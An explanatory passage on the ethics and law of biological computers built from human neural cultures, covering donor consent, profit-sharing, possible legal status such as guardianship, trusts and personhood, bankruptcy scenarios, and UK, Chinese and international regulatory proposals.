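Inarimori and colleagues point out that much of the evidence comes from small studies in a few regions, and that answers depend on how researchers frame the question. The studies mostly cover organoid research in general, so they don't show how many donors would object to computing in particular. A company could find out fairly cheaply by asking donors.

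### Specific, tiered and continuing consent

Under specific consent, the donor agrees to one described project, so she knows exactly what she is agreeing to. For this reason, scholars in work summarised by Medical Xpress recommend appropriate and specific consent for organoid research. But one sample can supply stem cells for decades, and having to find the donor before every experiment would severely limit research.

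Tiered consent gives the donor a list of uses to accept or refuse. She might allow research on disease but not brain organoids, or allow organoids but not computing. This needs only one conversation, and suppliers could label the cell line with her choices. But the list can include only uses that somebody has already thought of. A donor in 2010 couldn't have refused organoid intelligence, which didn't get its name until 2023. Someone would also have to decide whether a culture that plays Pong for a drug trial belongs under medicine or computing.

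Under continuing consent, which researchers often call dynamic consent, donors learn about new uses of their cells as they come up, usually through a website or an app, and can change their minds. This deals with unforeseen uses better than a list of permitted uses can. But it costs money, excludes people without internet access and relies on donors to keep reading messages about cells they may have forgotten. The laboratory also has to keep a link between the cells and the donor's name, which makes the donor's privacy harder to protect.

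A donor can feasibly withdraw her cells from use in biological computers even after her cell line has spread to many laboratories, though withdrawing published data is mostly impossible. If a computer's operator stopped making new cultures from her cells, the last of the old ones would die within about six months. The operator would then have to switch to another donor's cells, which would be inconvenient but a serious problem only if a customer were halfway through a long study.

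Consent is a special problem when donors are too young to understand and their parents decide for them. Both of DishBrain's human cell lines came from newborn boys. In the study of American donors, parents often wanted researchers to ask the children for their own consent when they grew up, which is possible only if the laboratory can still find them.

According to Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate*, the researchers who wrote in Nature propose an order of preference. Laboratories should first try to make new stem cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to computing. If they can't, they should ask the earlier donors again. If neither is possible, an independent ethics committee should decide whether the laboratories may use the existing cells.

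This order makes particular sense for computer companies, which need very few donors and could explain the project to ten volunteers in an afternoon. The usual objection to asking for more detailed consent concerns large biobanks, which hold samples from many thousands of people. Replacing an old cell line is hard, because researchers have spent years learning how those cells behave and a new donor's cells may behave differently, but it gets harder with every study that relies on the old line.

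Inarimori and colleagues suggest combining consent for governance with short, plain-language briefings whenever the research changes in an important way. They also want records that link each use of the cells to a valid consent. Julian Savulescu, a co-author, declares that he advises AminoChain, which develops technology for tracking donated samples. His role doesn't make the proposal wrong. Such records would be useful whatever form of consent a laboratory chose, because the next laboratory to use the cells can't respect a donor's refusal unless it knows about it.

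### Should donors share the profits?

Research participants disagree about payment. Inarimori and colleagues report that some compare giving cells to giving blood, while others would like news of the research, discounted medical care or money. The 19 Dutch patients generally accepted that companies would be involved but were strongly concerned about excessive profit and loss of control.

One argument for sharing income with donors is fairness. Everyone else who contributes to a biological computer gets paid, from the engineers to the electrode supplier, and without donors there would be no neurons. Payment also acknowledges that the cells came from a person. Hartung and colleagues describe an argument that companies make organoids acceptable as products by gradually detaching them from the people they came from, and that consent is one step in this process. If signing a consent form cuts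 the donor's connection to the cells, a continuing share of the income would be one way to maintain it.

However, a donor to a biological computer contributes very little, because almost all the value comes from later work. Lacks's cells were extraordinary in 1951, and Moore's produced unusual amounts of some valuable proteins, but a technician can make neurons from almost anybody's blood. If donors competed to supply blood, the price would probably fall to a modest payment for an hour's time and a needle in the arm, so donors would not get much even under Wertheimer's test of a fair price. Large rewards would also go to a few lucky people, because a company might use one volunteer's cells for twenty years and never use another's.

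The sums at stake are small so far. If customers rented all 140 of the machines in Melbourne and Singapore for a year at $300 a week each, they would pay about $2.2 million. A 1% royalty would be roughly $22,000, or $11,000 per donor if all the neurons came from two people. With 1,000 donors, each would get $22, and sending out the payments might cost more than that. A promised share of the profits could be worth even less, because a young company may not make any for years.

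People who know that their cells are valuable can bargain before giving them. Ted Slavin, an American with haemophilia whose blood was full of antibodies to hepatitis B, sold his serum to companies for up to $10 a millilitre and gave some to a scientist for research. PXE International, an organisation for people with a rare inherited disease, collected samples from its members and secured a share in the patent on the gene responsible. Both had something that researchers couldn't easily get elsewhere. People who donate cells for biological computers lack that advantage, so bargaining won't help them much.

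A common fund seems fairer than royalties for individuals. In 2000 the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international association of geneticists, recommended that companies profiting from genetic research give 1% to 3% of their annual net profit to health care or humanitarian work. This would suit people who gave cells to help the sick but whose cells were used to make money in a data centre, because at least some of the money would go to the cause they meant to support.

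Donors may want a say in how their cells are used more than they want money. In 2013, after scientists had published the HeLa genome without asking the Lacks family, the US National Institutes of Health agreed to put two family members on the group that reviews requests to see the data. The family got no payment. A company with two or three cell lines could offer its donors something similar at little cost, such as a seat on the committee that decides which uses to allow.

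## What legal status could such a system have?

Most legal systems divide the world into persons, who hold rights, and things, which persons own. *Embryos, Organoids and Robots* (Pizzetti, 2021) traces this division back to Roman law. Every human being is a natural person. Companies and public agencies are juridical persons, which the law creates because it is useful to let them own property and go to court. A neural culture is currently a thing, so unlike the donor of its cells, it cannot sue a company or turn down a contract.

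A sentient culture wouldn't fit well into the category of either thing or person. Unlike a chair, it would have interests of its own, but it couldn't use most of a person's rights, such as freedom of expression or movement. Animals are in a similar position, and statutes protect many of them from cruelty even though people own them. But those statutes usually leave out human tissue. Britain's Animal Welfare Act 2006, for example, covers only vertebrates "other than man". Neural organoids are neither humans nor animals, but Henry Greely notes in The Scientist's *Human neural organoid research needs better regulation* that one kind of committee reviews research on humans and another reviews research on animals.

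Writers disagree about how much legal status matters. According to *Ethics and regulation of neuronal optogenetics in the European Union*, the rules for making and using organoids depend heavily on their legal status. Fausch (2024), in *The law for mini-organ prototypes in a dish*, suspects that status may become less important, because a legislature can regulate the use of organoids without first classifying them. Swiss law already takes this approach to embryos in the laboratory, which are neither persons nor things but may not be studied beyond the seventh day of development.

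### Could a neural culture be a natural person?

Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2023), in *The legal personhood of human brain organoids*, consider natural and juridical personhood separately, because an entity can have one without the other. Lavazza and Pizzetti (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids as a new legal and ethical challenge*, raised an argument for natural personhood that starts from brain death. In many countries, a patient is legally dead once her brain has irreversibly stopped working, even if a machine keeps her heart beating. If the loss of brain activity ends natural personhood, perhaps human brain activity is enough to establish it. An organoid with brain-like rhythms might seem to meet that condition.

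One objection is that the brain matters in law because it makes the body work as a single organism, not because its neurons fire. Pizzetti cites a 1995 ruling in which the Italian Constitutional Court accepted brain death as the end of a person for this reason. An organoid would therefore need to be able to integrate a whole body, which present organoids cannot do.

The other objection is that a natural person has to be born. Fausch explains that in Swiss law a child is born when it has completely left its mother's body. An organoid never leaves a womb, so under current law it can't become a natural person, however mature it grows.

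Neither condition has much to do with feeling. A newborn under general anaesthetic meets both, but a culture would fail them even if it were in constant pain. Natural personhood is therefore a poor legal basis for protecting cultures from suffering.

Kataoka and colleagues agree that present organoids do not qualify, but they think both conditions may loosen. English common law protects babies born long before term. The US Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002 goes further, covering a baby at any stage of development who shows a sign of life such as a heartbeat or breathing. If a very simple body is enough, an organoid might one day have one. This is especially so because the brainstem controls breathing and heartbeat, and laboratories have already made brainstem organoids.

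This argument leaves out part of the Act. Although the Act relaxes the rule about maturity, it still requires a member of the human species to have come out of its mother.

Medicine also complicates the rule that legal personhood begins at birth. Kataoka and colleagues describe operations in which surgeons take a fetus out of the womb, treat it and put it back. Taken literally, the rule makes the fetus a person during the operation, so the surgeons then return a person to the womb. Artificial wombs would cause similar confusion. But a legislature could fix both problems by rewriting the rule for fetuses, and it would have no reason to mention a layer of neurons on a chip.

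The better argument for personhood, from Kataoka and colleagues, assumes that the law should treat similar entities alike, whatever their origin. They imagine someone connecting a brain organoid to other organs grown from the same stem cells until the organs worked together as a body. The result would be hard to distinguish from a clone of the donor, which many countries prohibit making. If that body were just like a newborn's, it would be deeply wrong to deny it personhood because it had no mother. The argument succeeds for a complete human being, but it doesn't extend to a biological computer, which is very different from one.

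Fausch suggests a much lower threshold, under which the law could arguably treat a brain organoid as a human being if it were even minimally sentient. Mice are sentient too, so her proposal must depend mostly on the organoid's human origin. She also thinks it is too early to grant organoids personhood because they wouldn't survive a day without professional care. That is a weak reason, since the same is true of many premature babies.

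### Could it be a juridical person?

Kataoka and colleagues compare three theories of why a company can be a juridical person. Under the aggregate theory, a company is a convenient symbol for the people behind it, so the theory doesn't suit a neural culture, which isn't made up of people. Under the real entity theory, a company exists independently of its members and deserves personhood because of its own characteristics. Present cultures have no suitable characteristics, but the capacity for pleasure and pain might qualify. Under the artificial person theory, personhood is a fiction that the law can give to anything for a practical purpose, so a culture could have it once someone identified a good purpose.

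They look for such a purpose in three existing debates, about animals, rivers and software. The debate about animals offers the most obvious one, protecting their welfare. In 2021 a federal court in Ohio allowed lawyers for the hippopotamuses living along the Magdalena River in Colombia to question two experts in Ohio for use in a Colombian lawsuit. Kataoka and colleagues report that the court recognised the hippos' juridical personhood, but it only granted a request that a US statute lets any "interested person" make. Nobody opposed the request, and the court did not rule that hippos hold rights.

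The Whanganui River in New Zealand is a much stronger precedent. Parliament made it a legal person in 2017, with guardians to speak for it, reflecting the Māori view that the river is a living whole that nobody can own. Kataoka and colleagues infer that public attitudes could lead a society to grant personhood to organoids, even unconscious ones. This is possible, but the river's status settled a dispute that local Māori had pursued since the nineteenth century. No community has a comparable relationship with neurons on a chip, and it isn't clear what a guardian would protect if the neurons felt nothing.

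Legal personhood for software is usually meant to settle who holds a copyright or pays for damage. Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, rank these questions among the most urgent for computers containing organoids, because they expect such computers to produce text, images or music before long. But holding a copyright wouldn't protect a culture from pain. Making the culture liable could even help the company at everyone else's expense, if an injured customer had to sue a culture with no money. The European Parliament suggested electronic personality for robots in 2017 but saw no need for it by 2020.

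It is also hard to decide which entity would be the person. Kataoka and colleagues say that, strictly, the person in a biological computer would be the hybrid of tissue and machine. If so, the person could survive while its tissue died and a technician replaced it twice a year, much as a company outlives its staff. That would suit copyright but would not protect whatever can suffer. If each culture were a person instead, an operator with 1,000 units would have to register about 2,000 new persons a year.

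### Would it diminish human beings?

Lavazza and Pizzetti conclude that organoids currently have no special rights beyond those that apply to human biological material. But if an organoid were sentient, it might have a claim to moral status, and the law might have to adapt. They see a starting point in the two reasons for animal welfare laws, which are to protect animals and to respect the public's feelings about their suffering. Both reasons could apply to organoids, though people might sympathise less with something that can't cry out.

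Some writers stop short of legal personhood for organoids because they think it would reduce human dignity by putting a detached piece of human tissue on the same legal level as a whole human being. Kataoka and colleagues reply that companies are legal persons without being human, and no one thinks that they insult human dignity. The objection would work against making organoids natural persons, since the law would then treat a piece of tissue as a human being, but it doesn't work against giving them juridical personhood, the kind companies have.

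The reply seems right. In his later article, Pizzetti objects more specifically to giving organoids human dignity, but a culture wouldn't need human dignity to have a right not to suffer. Laws against cruelty to dogs, for example, don't imply that dogs have human dignity.

Pizzetti also describes a status between person and thing. A 2004 Italian law on fertility treatment calls the embryo a "subject" with rights. Pizzetti interprets this as giving the embryo some fundamental rights without the full capacity of a person. The European Court of Human Rights has also said that embryos are not mere possessions. Pizzetti denies this status to organoids because, unlike embryos, they can't develop into human beings.

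Pizzetti suggests that legal subjectivity might suit advanced software because it acts autonomously in the world, even though software, like a neural culture, can't develop into a human being. If acting autonomously is a good enough reason to give software a limited legal status, feeling is surely a good enough reason to give one to a culture. Browning and Veit (2023) defend sentience as the basis for protection and question what could justify basing it on the kind of entity something is. Pizzetti does leave room for legislation on very sophisticated organoids in the distant future.

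### Happy the elephant

Jowitt (2023), in *On the Legal Status of Human Cerebral Organoids*, thinks animal law shows what happens when legislatures wait too long to address such questions. His example is Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about 40 years, many of them without a companion. In 2005 she became the first of her species to recognise herself in a mirror. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, applied on her behalf for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify holding someone or release them.

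The New York courts treated legal persons and property as opposites, and only persons could have rights. Happy was property. In June 2022 the state's highest court rejected her final appeal by five votes to two. Jowitt examines four reasons in Chief Judge DiFiore's majority opinion:

- DiFiore wrote that habeas corpus is for human beings. Jowitt replies that the New York constitution says "person", and whether Happy was a person was the question before the court.
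- She thought that only beings capable of bearing duties can have rights. But children have rights before they have most duties, and English law doesn't hold a nine-year-old criminally responsible.
- She feared that a ruling for Happy would destabilise society. Jowitt agrees that it would, but says that this doesn't answer the legal question. He likens her argument to protecting the majority's comfort from the rights of a previously marginalised group.
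- She considered animal rights a political question for the legislature. Jowitt thinks that this reason decided the case. The dissenting judges replied that courts have always developed the common law, which is where habeas corpus comes from.

On Jowitt's reading, every judge accepted that Happy had advanced capacities that might make her deserving of rights. The court thus recognised that she had a moral claim but held that the law could do nothing for her. He wants regulators to settle the status of organoids before a court treats them the same way. In *The Moral and Legal Status of Human Neural Organoids* (2024), he adds that judges in several jurisdictions say they lack the expertise and authority to resolve questions of status.

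Søren Holm and Jonathan Lewis, whom Jowitt quotes, see no legal problem in owning a conscious organoid, because the law already lets people own conscious animals. Jowitt answers that he is criticising the law's treatment of animals. He is right that existing practice can't justify itself. But Holm and Lewis's comparison makes it harder to claim that ownership and protection are incompatible, since in most countries an owner who starves her dog commits a crime.

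Happy's case also differs from a culture's because her lawyers wanted her moved to a sanctuary, where she could roam with other elephants. They didn't accuse the zoo of breaking welfare laws. A culture has no use for liberty, and removing it from its machine would kill it. It could need adequate care and protection from unpleasant signals, and welfare laws can require both without making the culture a legal person.

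Jowitt also moves too quickly from possible sentience to moral status. He argues that organoids may be close to sentience or already sentient, so we should see them as moral patients, beings with moral status. A serious chance of sentience can justify precautions, but it doesn't show that the organoid is a moral patient, just as a suspicious package can justify clearing a station even if it isn't a bomb.

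His advice to act early still seems sound, because courts are unpredictable. In 2016 an Argentine judge granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee called Cecilia, who went to a sanctuary in Brazil. In January 2025 the Supreme Court of Colorado unanimously refused habeas corpus to five elephants. A legislature that considers the question beforehand can at least treat similar neural cultures alike.

### Between property and personhood

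The simplest reform would leave the culture as property that its owner could sell, but require the owner to avoid causing it unnecessary suffering. Jowitt supports giving organoids at least the protection that British law gives laboratory animals, though he considers this weak because they would remain property. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* (2024) also discusses adding to existing rules to protect the interests of the tissue itself. To enforce such protections, officials would need access to the machines and some way of recognising suffering.

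The law could also create a third category for such systems, separate from persons and things. Austria's civil code has said since 1988 that animals are not things, and Germany, Switzerland and others have similar provisions. Fausch notes that in Switzerland the rules for things still apply to animals. There are some exceptions. When a Swiss couple separate, for instance, a court can give a jointly owned pet to whoever will look after it better. A third category therefore helps only as much as the special rules that go with it. Lavazza, in *Human Cerebral Organoids*, suggests calling conscious organoids "special evolving entities" and proposes some general rules to protect them.

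A legislature could also appoint a guardian with power to sue on the culture's behalf. An Oregon case shows why this matters. After the former owner of a horse called Justice pleaded guilty to neglecting him, an animal charity sued her in the horse's name for the cost of his future care. In 2022 the state's Court of Appeals held that a horse can't bring a lawsuit, so Justice had no way to claim for harm that was already recognised under criminal law.

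The operator profits from the culture, so it shouldn't be the guardian. The donor isn't an obvious choice either. Kataoka and colleagues argue in their 2024 article that a donor's right to decide about her cells may not extend to harming a third party, such as a sentient organoid. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River two guardians, one nominated by the Māori groups connected with it and the other by the government. A culture could similarly have one guardian who understands neurons and another who has no stake in the industry.

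The law may be able to give such a system a guardian without creating a new kind of legal person. Every American state lets people leave money in trust for a pet. The pet has no legal rights over the money, but someone named in the trust or appointed by a court can sue a trustee who spends it on himself. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted, also allows trusts for other non-charitable purposes for up to 21 years, which is long enough for cultures that live six months.

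Limited juridical personhood would give the culture a few rights of its own, such as a right not to suffer needlessly and a right to own money for its care. The legal scholar Visa Kurki argues in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019) that personhood, like ownership, is a bundle of separate elements, so a culture could have some without the rest. Making a culture a legal person would not by itself stop people from selling or destroying it, since a company is a legal person and its shareholders can sell it or wind it up. Legislators who want to prevent this would have to write that protection into the law.

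### Would Utah's ban cover human neurons?

Some American states have tried to rule out extensions of legal personhood in advance. A 2024 Utah statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, plants, nonhuman animals and several other things. Human tissue isn't on the list. A culture of human neurons is alive, so it isn't inanimate in the ordinary sense, and it isn't a nonhuman animal. An opponent of personhood might still argue that the whole machine is artificial intelligence, especially if its maker had advertised it that way.

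The list ends with any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not a human being. A domain is the broadest group in biological classification, and humans share theirs with mice, oak trees and yeast. The ban probably covers a human neuron, which isn't a human being but belongs to that domain if it belongs to any. A lawyer for the culture could answer that taxonomists classify organisms, not parts of them. In 1991 Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed that Henrietta Lacks's cells had become a new species, which would bring those cells more clearly under the ban, but few biologists accepted the proposal.

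Idaho's 2022 statute denies personhood only to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Because the list has no catch-all, it may not exclude cultures of human neural tissue. Mouse cultures would be easier to exclude as animal material. The species of the cells could then affect a culture's legal status even if it made no difference to whether the culture felt anything.

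These statutes rule out personhood but still allow legal protection. Utah could punish an operator for making a culture suffer, or let a trustee spend money on its care. Companies are not on Utah's list of things that cannot be legal persons, so a non-profit company could own the cultures and have a duty to look after them.

### Comparing the options

The table describes a typical version of each status for a sentient culture. A legislature could make any of them stricter or looser.

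| Status | May someone sell it? | May someone rent it out? | May someone alter it? | May someone end it? | Who can enforce its interests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary property | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Property with welfare duties | Yes | Yes, if the use causes no needless suffering | Yes, within the same limit | Yes, if painlessly | Inspectors and prosecutors |
| Separate category | Yes, unless a special rule forbids it | Yes, within any special rules | Yes, within any special rules | Yes, within any special rules | Whoever the special rules name |
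| Property with a guardian | Yes, but the guardian's powers continue under the new owner | Yes, unless the guardian gets a court to stop it | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the same exception | The guardian |
| Limited juridical person | No, if the law bars ownership of it | Only on terms its guardian accepts | Only with its guardian's approval | Only on grounds the law sets out | The guardian, in the culture's own name |

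### If the company goes bankrupt

Suppose a company with 1,000 sentient cultures runs out of money. The cells need fresh fluid within a few days, so a court can't take months to decide what happens to them. American bankruptcy law is a useful test because it already has rules for several similar situations. A trustee takes over the company's property and tries to raise as much money as possible for its creditors.

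If the cultures are ordinary property, the trustee will probably sell the machines, the patents and the stem cells. The cultures cost money every day and will soon die anyway, so unless a buyer appears quickly, the trustee has good reason to switch them off. Nobody can object on their behalf. This would be bad for a culture that starved slowly, but it might not be bad for one that died painlessly, if it had only momentary feelings.

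Welfare duties would forbid a bankrupt company's trustee from letting its neural cultures die slowly. US federal law requires the trustee to manage property in line with state law, so a state ban on letting cultures suffer would still apply. The trustee could sell the cultures or end them painlessly. But trustees can also abandon burdensome property, which would return the cultures to a company with no money. In *Midlantic National Bank* (1986), the US Supreme Court stopped a trustee from abandoning toxic waste in breach of laws that protected public health and safety. Suffering cells don't threaten the public, so a statute would have to extend this limit on abandonment to cover them.

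Putting the cultures in a separate legal category would make little difference without a special rule for bankruptcy. Switzerland protects household pets from seizure for their owner's debts, but not animals kept for profit. A Swiss court that treated cultures like animals would presumably let creditors seize those that a company such as FinalSpark rented out.

A guardian could ask the court to require care for the cultures during the sale, question the buyers' plans, or insist on a painless end. If the cultures were in constant distress, the guardian might ask the court to end them even if the trustee wanted to keep negotiating with a buyer. American law already has a similar role. When a hospital or nursing home goes bankrupt, the court normally appoints an ombudsman to monitor the patients' care and represent their interests.

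Juridical personhood without money could leave the cultures worse off than being property. The trustee couldn't sell them to pay the company's debts, because they would no longer be among its assets. But the machines that kept them alive would still belong to the company, and its creditors could demand their sale. Unless the law gave the cultures priority, a claim for their upkeep might rank alongside the unpaid electricity bill. A buyer would look after cultures it could rent out, but no one would have a financial reason to take on 1,000 persons who couldn't pay for their own upkeep.

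The Coulston Foundation, a New Mexico laboratory, faced this problem in 2002, when it was close to bankruptcy and held 266 chimpanzees. A charity, Save the Chimps, took over the laboratory with the help of a $3.7 million grant. The chimpanzees were lucky that a donor cared, and they needed support for decades.

Cultures would be far cheaper to support because they live so briefly. If the ages of 1,000 cultures were evenly spread over a six-month lifespan, they would have three months left on average, or about 91,000 days of care in total. Changing the fluid daily, at an assumed $5 each time including labour, would cost $455,000. Electricity would add about $13,000, at 30 watts a machine and 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. Together, these costs equal roughly eleven days' income for a facility that rents out all 1,000 units at $300 a week each.

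A legislature could therefore require every operator to put that amount in trust before it starts. The trust would have to be separate from the company so that creditors couldn't reach it, and a guardian would need the power to spend the money. Together with welfare duties, the trust would protect the cultures in a bankruptcy better than personhood alone, and even Utah could adopt this arrangement.

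## What rules could protect such systems while their sentience is uncertain?

A legislature could set up trusts and appoint guardians for neural cultures it knew to be sentient, but no legislature knows that about any culture yet. In the meantime, companies choose what tissue to grow and what signals to send it, under rules that legislators wrote to protect research participants, laboratory animals and tissue donors rather than the cultures themselves.

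### Where the existing rules stop

The clearest example of the gap is in the UK. Parliament passed the Human Tissue Act 2004 after scandals in which hospitals had kept organs without proper consent. As the Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains, the Act requires consent for storing and using human tissue in research, and a regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, licenses the places that store it. The Act covers anything that includes human cells, apart from eggs and sperm, so it covers a sample of a donor's skin. But it excludes material created outside the body, so the Authority has no power over stem cells made from that skin or over the neurons that grow from them. Parliament could hardly have planned for this, because scientists first made such stem cells from adult human tissue in 2007.

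A laboratory that starts from an embryo faces more rules, but the law on embryo research stops applying when a scientist takes the embryo apart to make a line of stem cells. A committee at the UK Stem Cell Bank then reviews projects that use the line, though the Bank isn't a statutory regulator. Nobody has to submit stem cells made from skin or blood, which biological computers mostly use.

Ethics committees for human research protect the participants, and the only participant here is the donor. British law on animal experiments protects living vertebrates other than humans, as well as octopuses and their relatives. A scientist who puts a human organoid into a rat's brain needs a licence because the law protects the rat, but she doesn't need one to connect the same organoid to a computer. This difference makes sense if the rat can suffer and the organoid can't.

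Other countries have similar gaps, according to the Council. In the United States, much depends on who funds the research. Federal funders restrict research on embryos and set conditions for using embryonic stem cells, but researchers can use private money for work that federal money can't fund. Organoids made from adult cells are largely unregulated at the federal level.

Germany is much stricter about embryos. It bans making them for research, and scientists may use only imported embryonic stem cells that date from before May 2007, with official approval for each project. Those restrictions don't apply to stem cells made from adult tissue. If two organoids were identical in every way that affects feeling, only one grown from embryonic stem cells would need approval. Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, nevertheless considers organoid research in the dish adequately regulated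 for now.

China has gone furthest. In April 2025 a national ethics committee issued what the Council believes are the world's first guidelines specifically for organoids. They call for specialised review committees and for researchers to monitor neural organoids for signs of consciousness, using electrical recordings and other biological markers. Of these sets of rules, only China's directly addresses what the tissue might experience. But the guidelines don't include numerical thresholds, and electrical recordings are of limited use to a committee that doesn't know which patterns should concern it.

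Universities, journals and funders in many countries follow the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research. The guidelines sort research into work that scientists need only report, work that needs specialist review, and work that nobody should do. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the Asilomar Conference's report on an international meeting in California in November 2025, notes that scientists need only report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the organoids are. The society has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years, and some people at the meeting doubted that sentience was within its expertise.

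### Koplin and Savulescu's six conditions

Koplin and Savulescu base their limits on the development of the human fetus. Some estimates put the start of consciousness at about 25 weeks of pregnancy and the start of pain at about 30, but they think that nobody can rule out sentience at 20. They would therefore let researchers treat a brain organoid as ordinary human tissue until it resembles the brain of a 20-week fetus. From then on, researchers should assume that it might be conscious and meet six conditions:

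- The research is important enough to outweigh its costs, including any harm to the organoids.
- Researchers couldn't do it with organoids that lack consciousness or with other material that feels nothing.
- They use as few organoids as they can.
- The organoids have no more capacity to suffer than the research needs.
- The researchers design the work to keep suffering to a minimum.
- They don't inflict severe, long-lasting suffering unless some critically important purpose requires it.

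Most of these rules come from the ethics of animal experiments, especially the "three Rs", under which scientists replace animals where possible, reduce the number they use and refine procedures to cause less pain. The rules also involve weighing harm against benefit. A study that might prevent dementia could justify more discomfort than one that made a robot slightly quicker, and if the possible harm is tiny, even a modest benefit might be enough.

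Koplin and Savulescu were writing about medical research. A computer company would find the second condition much harder to meet than a medical laboratory would, because silicon can usually do the same job. They also think organoids might develop more advanced abilities by interacting with their surroundings, for instance through a robotic body, and want researchers to screen for such abilities. A reviewer would therefore have more to check in a closed-loop system than in an organoid kept in an incubator.

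Reviewers would find it hard to decide when an organoid has reached the 20-week stage. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that scientists have kept some organoids alive for five years, and that some very old ones have developed features similar to those of a newborn's brain. Yet organoids have no blood supply and lack most of the brain's large-scale structure. Reviewers might therefore place the same organoid well past the limit if they look at its cells, but nowhere near it if they look at its anatomy. A flat culture doesn't resemble a fetal brain at any age, so this test would never restrict its use, even if it somehow began to feel something.

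Koplin and Savulescu accept that the test is crude and would like to add a measure of how tissue responds to stimulation, but the existing measure of this kind is unreliable for cultures. The limit itself is also open to dispute. It would be six or seven weeks earlier under Birch's cautious threshold for a human fetus, which is the start of the second trimester.

### Extending the law on animal experiments

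In "Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle" (2021), Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning proposed bringing organoids under the laws that govern research on animals, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Their general principle is that doubt about whether a being is sentient shouldn't delay proportionate protection against severe threats to its welfare.

Britain has already applied this principle to crabs, lobsters and octopuses. Birch, Browning and three colleagues reviewed the evidence for the government in 2021, using eight criteria that covered nervous systems and behaviour. They didn't have to prove that the animals feel pain, and Parliament recognised them as sentient the following year. A review of neural cultures could work the same way, though it would have to rely mostly on the nervous-system criteria, because cultures show so little behaviour that an observer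 can interpret.

British law requires three licences for an animal experiment: one for the laboratory, one for the researcher and one for the project. A local committee reviews the project before the Home Office decides whether to license it. Private companies need these licences just as universities do, which is the main advantage of Birch and Browning's suggestion over voluntary guidance.

Parliament couldn't regulate biological computers just by adding organoids to the list of protected animals. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 covers procedures with a scientific or educational purpose, so a company that used organoids to answer customers' enquiries might not need a licence. The Act also applies only to procedures that may cause at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as the skilled insertion of a needle. A vet can roughly judge this for a mouse, but nobody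 can say whether four seconds of noise would be better or worse than a needle for an organoid. Parliament would have to cover commercial use and replace the needle test with something an inspector could apply to a culture, such as a list of signals that need permission.

### The Nuffield Council's nine recommendations

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics prefers guidance to legislation for now. Its recommendations of May 2026 are for the UK:

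1. The government should work out how it could regulate new biotechnologies by statute in future.
2. Tissue banks, regulators, journal editors, neuroscientists and funders should write guidance together, including a shared definition of sentience and a list of features that may indicate it.
3. Tissue banks should refuse requests from abroad if the intended use would break British law or fall short of accepted British ethical standards.
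4. Funders should pay for studies of what the British public thinks, including any limits people would set.
5. Research institutions, both academic and commercial, should log every project that makes or uses neural organoids, and researchers should update the entry if their plans change.
6. Biobanks, institutions, funders and regulators should discuss how to collect this information centrally.
7. The Home Office should update its 2016 guidance on putting human material into animals.
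8. Institutions and biobanks should review their consent forms and mention organoids where they can foresee such uses.
9. Scientists and editors should use standard terms for organoids and follow the national agreement on research integrity.

The second and fifth of these could affect biological computers considerably, though none is specifically about them. The Council says closer ethical review might be needed, for example, if the tissue is as complex as that of a protected animal, if it is connected to a computer that lets it interact with its surroundings, or if an experiment is intended to reproduce responses to pain. An organoid in a closed loop already has such a connection. Closer review wouldn't imply that the work was wrong or had to stop.

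The third recommendation could matter to foreign companies that order British cells. But a cell bank would have to decide whether renting out neurons met accepted British standards, and Britain doesn't have any for that yet.

The wording may also exclude the CL1, the industry's best-known product. The Council's guidance covers "neural organoids and similar models", meaning tissue that organises itself in three dimensions, including assembloids, but the CL1 contains a flat layer of neurons. A company could apparently keep its work out of the log by growing its cells flat. This does little harm while flat cultures are also the simplest, but the guidance would be harder to avoid if it defined tissue by what it can do.

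The Council gives several reasons for not legislating now. Present organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience, and the Council knows of no other evidence that they need statutory protection. Science moves faster than Parliament, so a detailed statute might soon be out of date. A law about one technology might also miss the next one that raises the same problem. Still, the Council's first recommendation is to prepare the options in advance, so that Parliament doesn't wait for a scandal and then legislate in haste.

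These are good reasons not to write detailed rules about tissue that nobody has made, but weaker reasons not to pass a short law that only requires registration. The Council wants to keep the need for legislation under review and thinks a central record would help, but it concedes that nobody can make a company contribute to one without legislation. Companies with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Parliament could require operators to state what kind of tissue they keep, how much of it and for what purpose, without restricting any research. The Council points out that there is no obvious body to run the register, but that seems solvable for a field this small.

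### The working group in Singapore

The Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group, which met in Singapore in November 2024, reached a broadly similar consensus. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* recommends evidence-based debate, proper consent, rules that adapt as the science changes, and proportionate responses to worries about consciousness. It also recommends comparing organoids with related experimental models before deciding that they need special treatment.

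The group regards the difference between flat cultures and organoids as one of degree. Organoids sometimes have more mature cells or more complex activity, but the right treatment can produce complex activity in a flat culture too. If the group is right, a rule for biological computers that covered every organoid and no flat culture would draw the line in the wrong place.

The group suggests measuring traits linked to consciousness each time scientists make tissue that is more complex or can do more. A company would have to test each new type of culture before introducing it, but not every dish. The group adds that organoids designed to reproduce the brain's reward pathways may need particular attention, because these pathways might be necessary for suffering. Such organoids would include the dopamine-supplying assembloids that some engineers hope to build.

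The group also warns that combining organoids with artificial intelligence could produce hybrids with unpredictable abilities, and that existing guidelines may be inadequate for them. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs is one of the paper's six joint first authors, so the company helped shape advice that could affect its business. His knowledge of the cells is useful to such a group, but a regulator should also consult people who don't sell them.

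### The Asilomar meeting

A year later, scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists spent three days at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of combining DNA from different species. The 2025 participants discussed what kind of international body could monitor organoid research and advise the committees that review it, but they didn't try to write rules.

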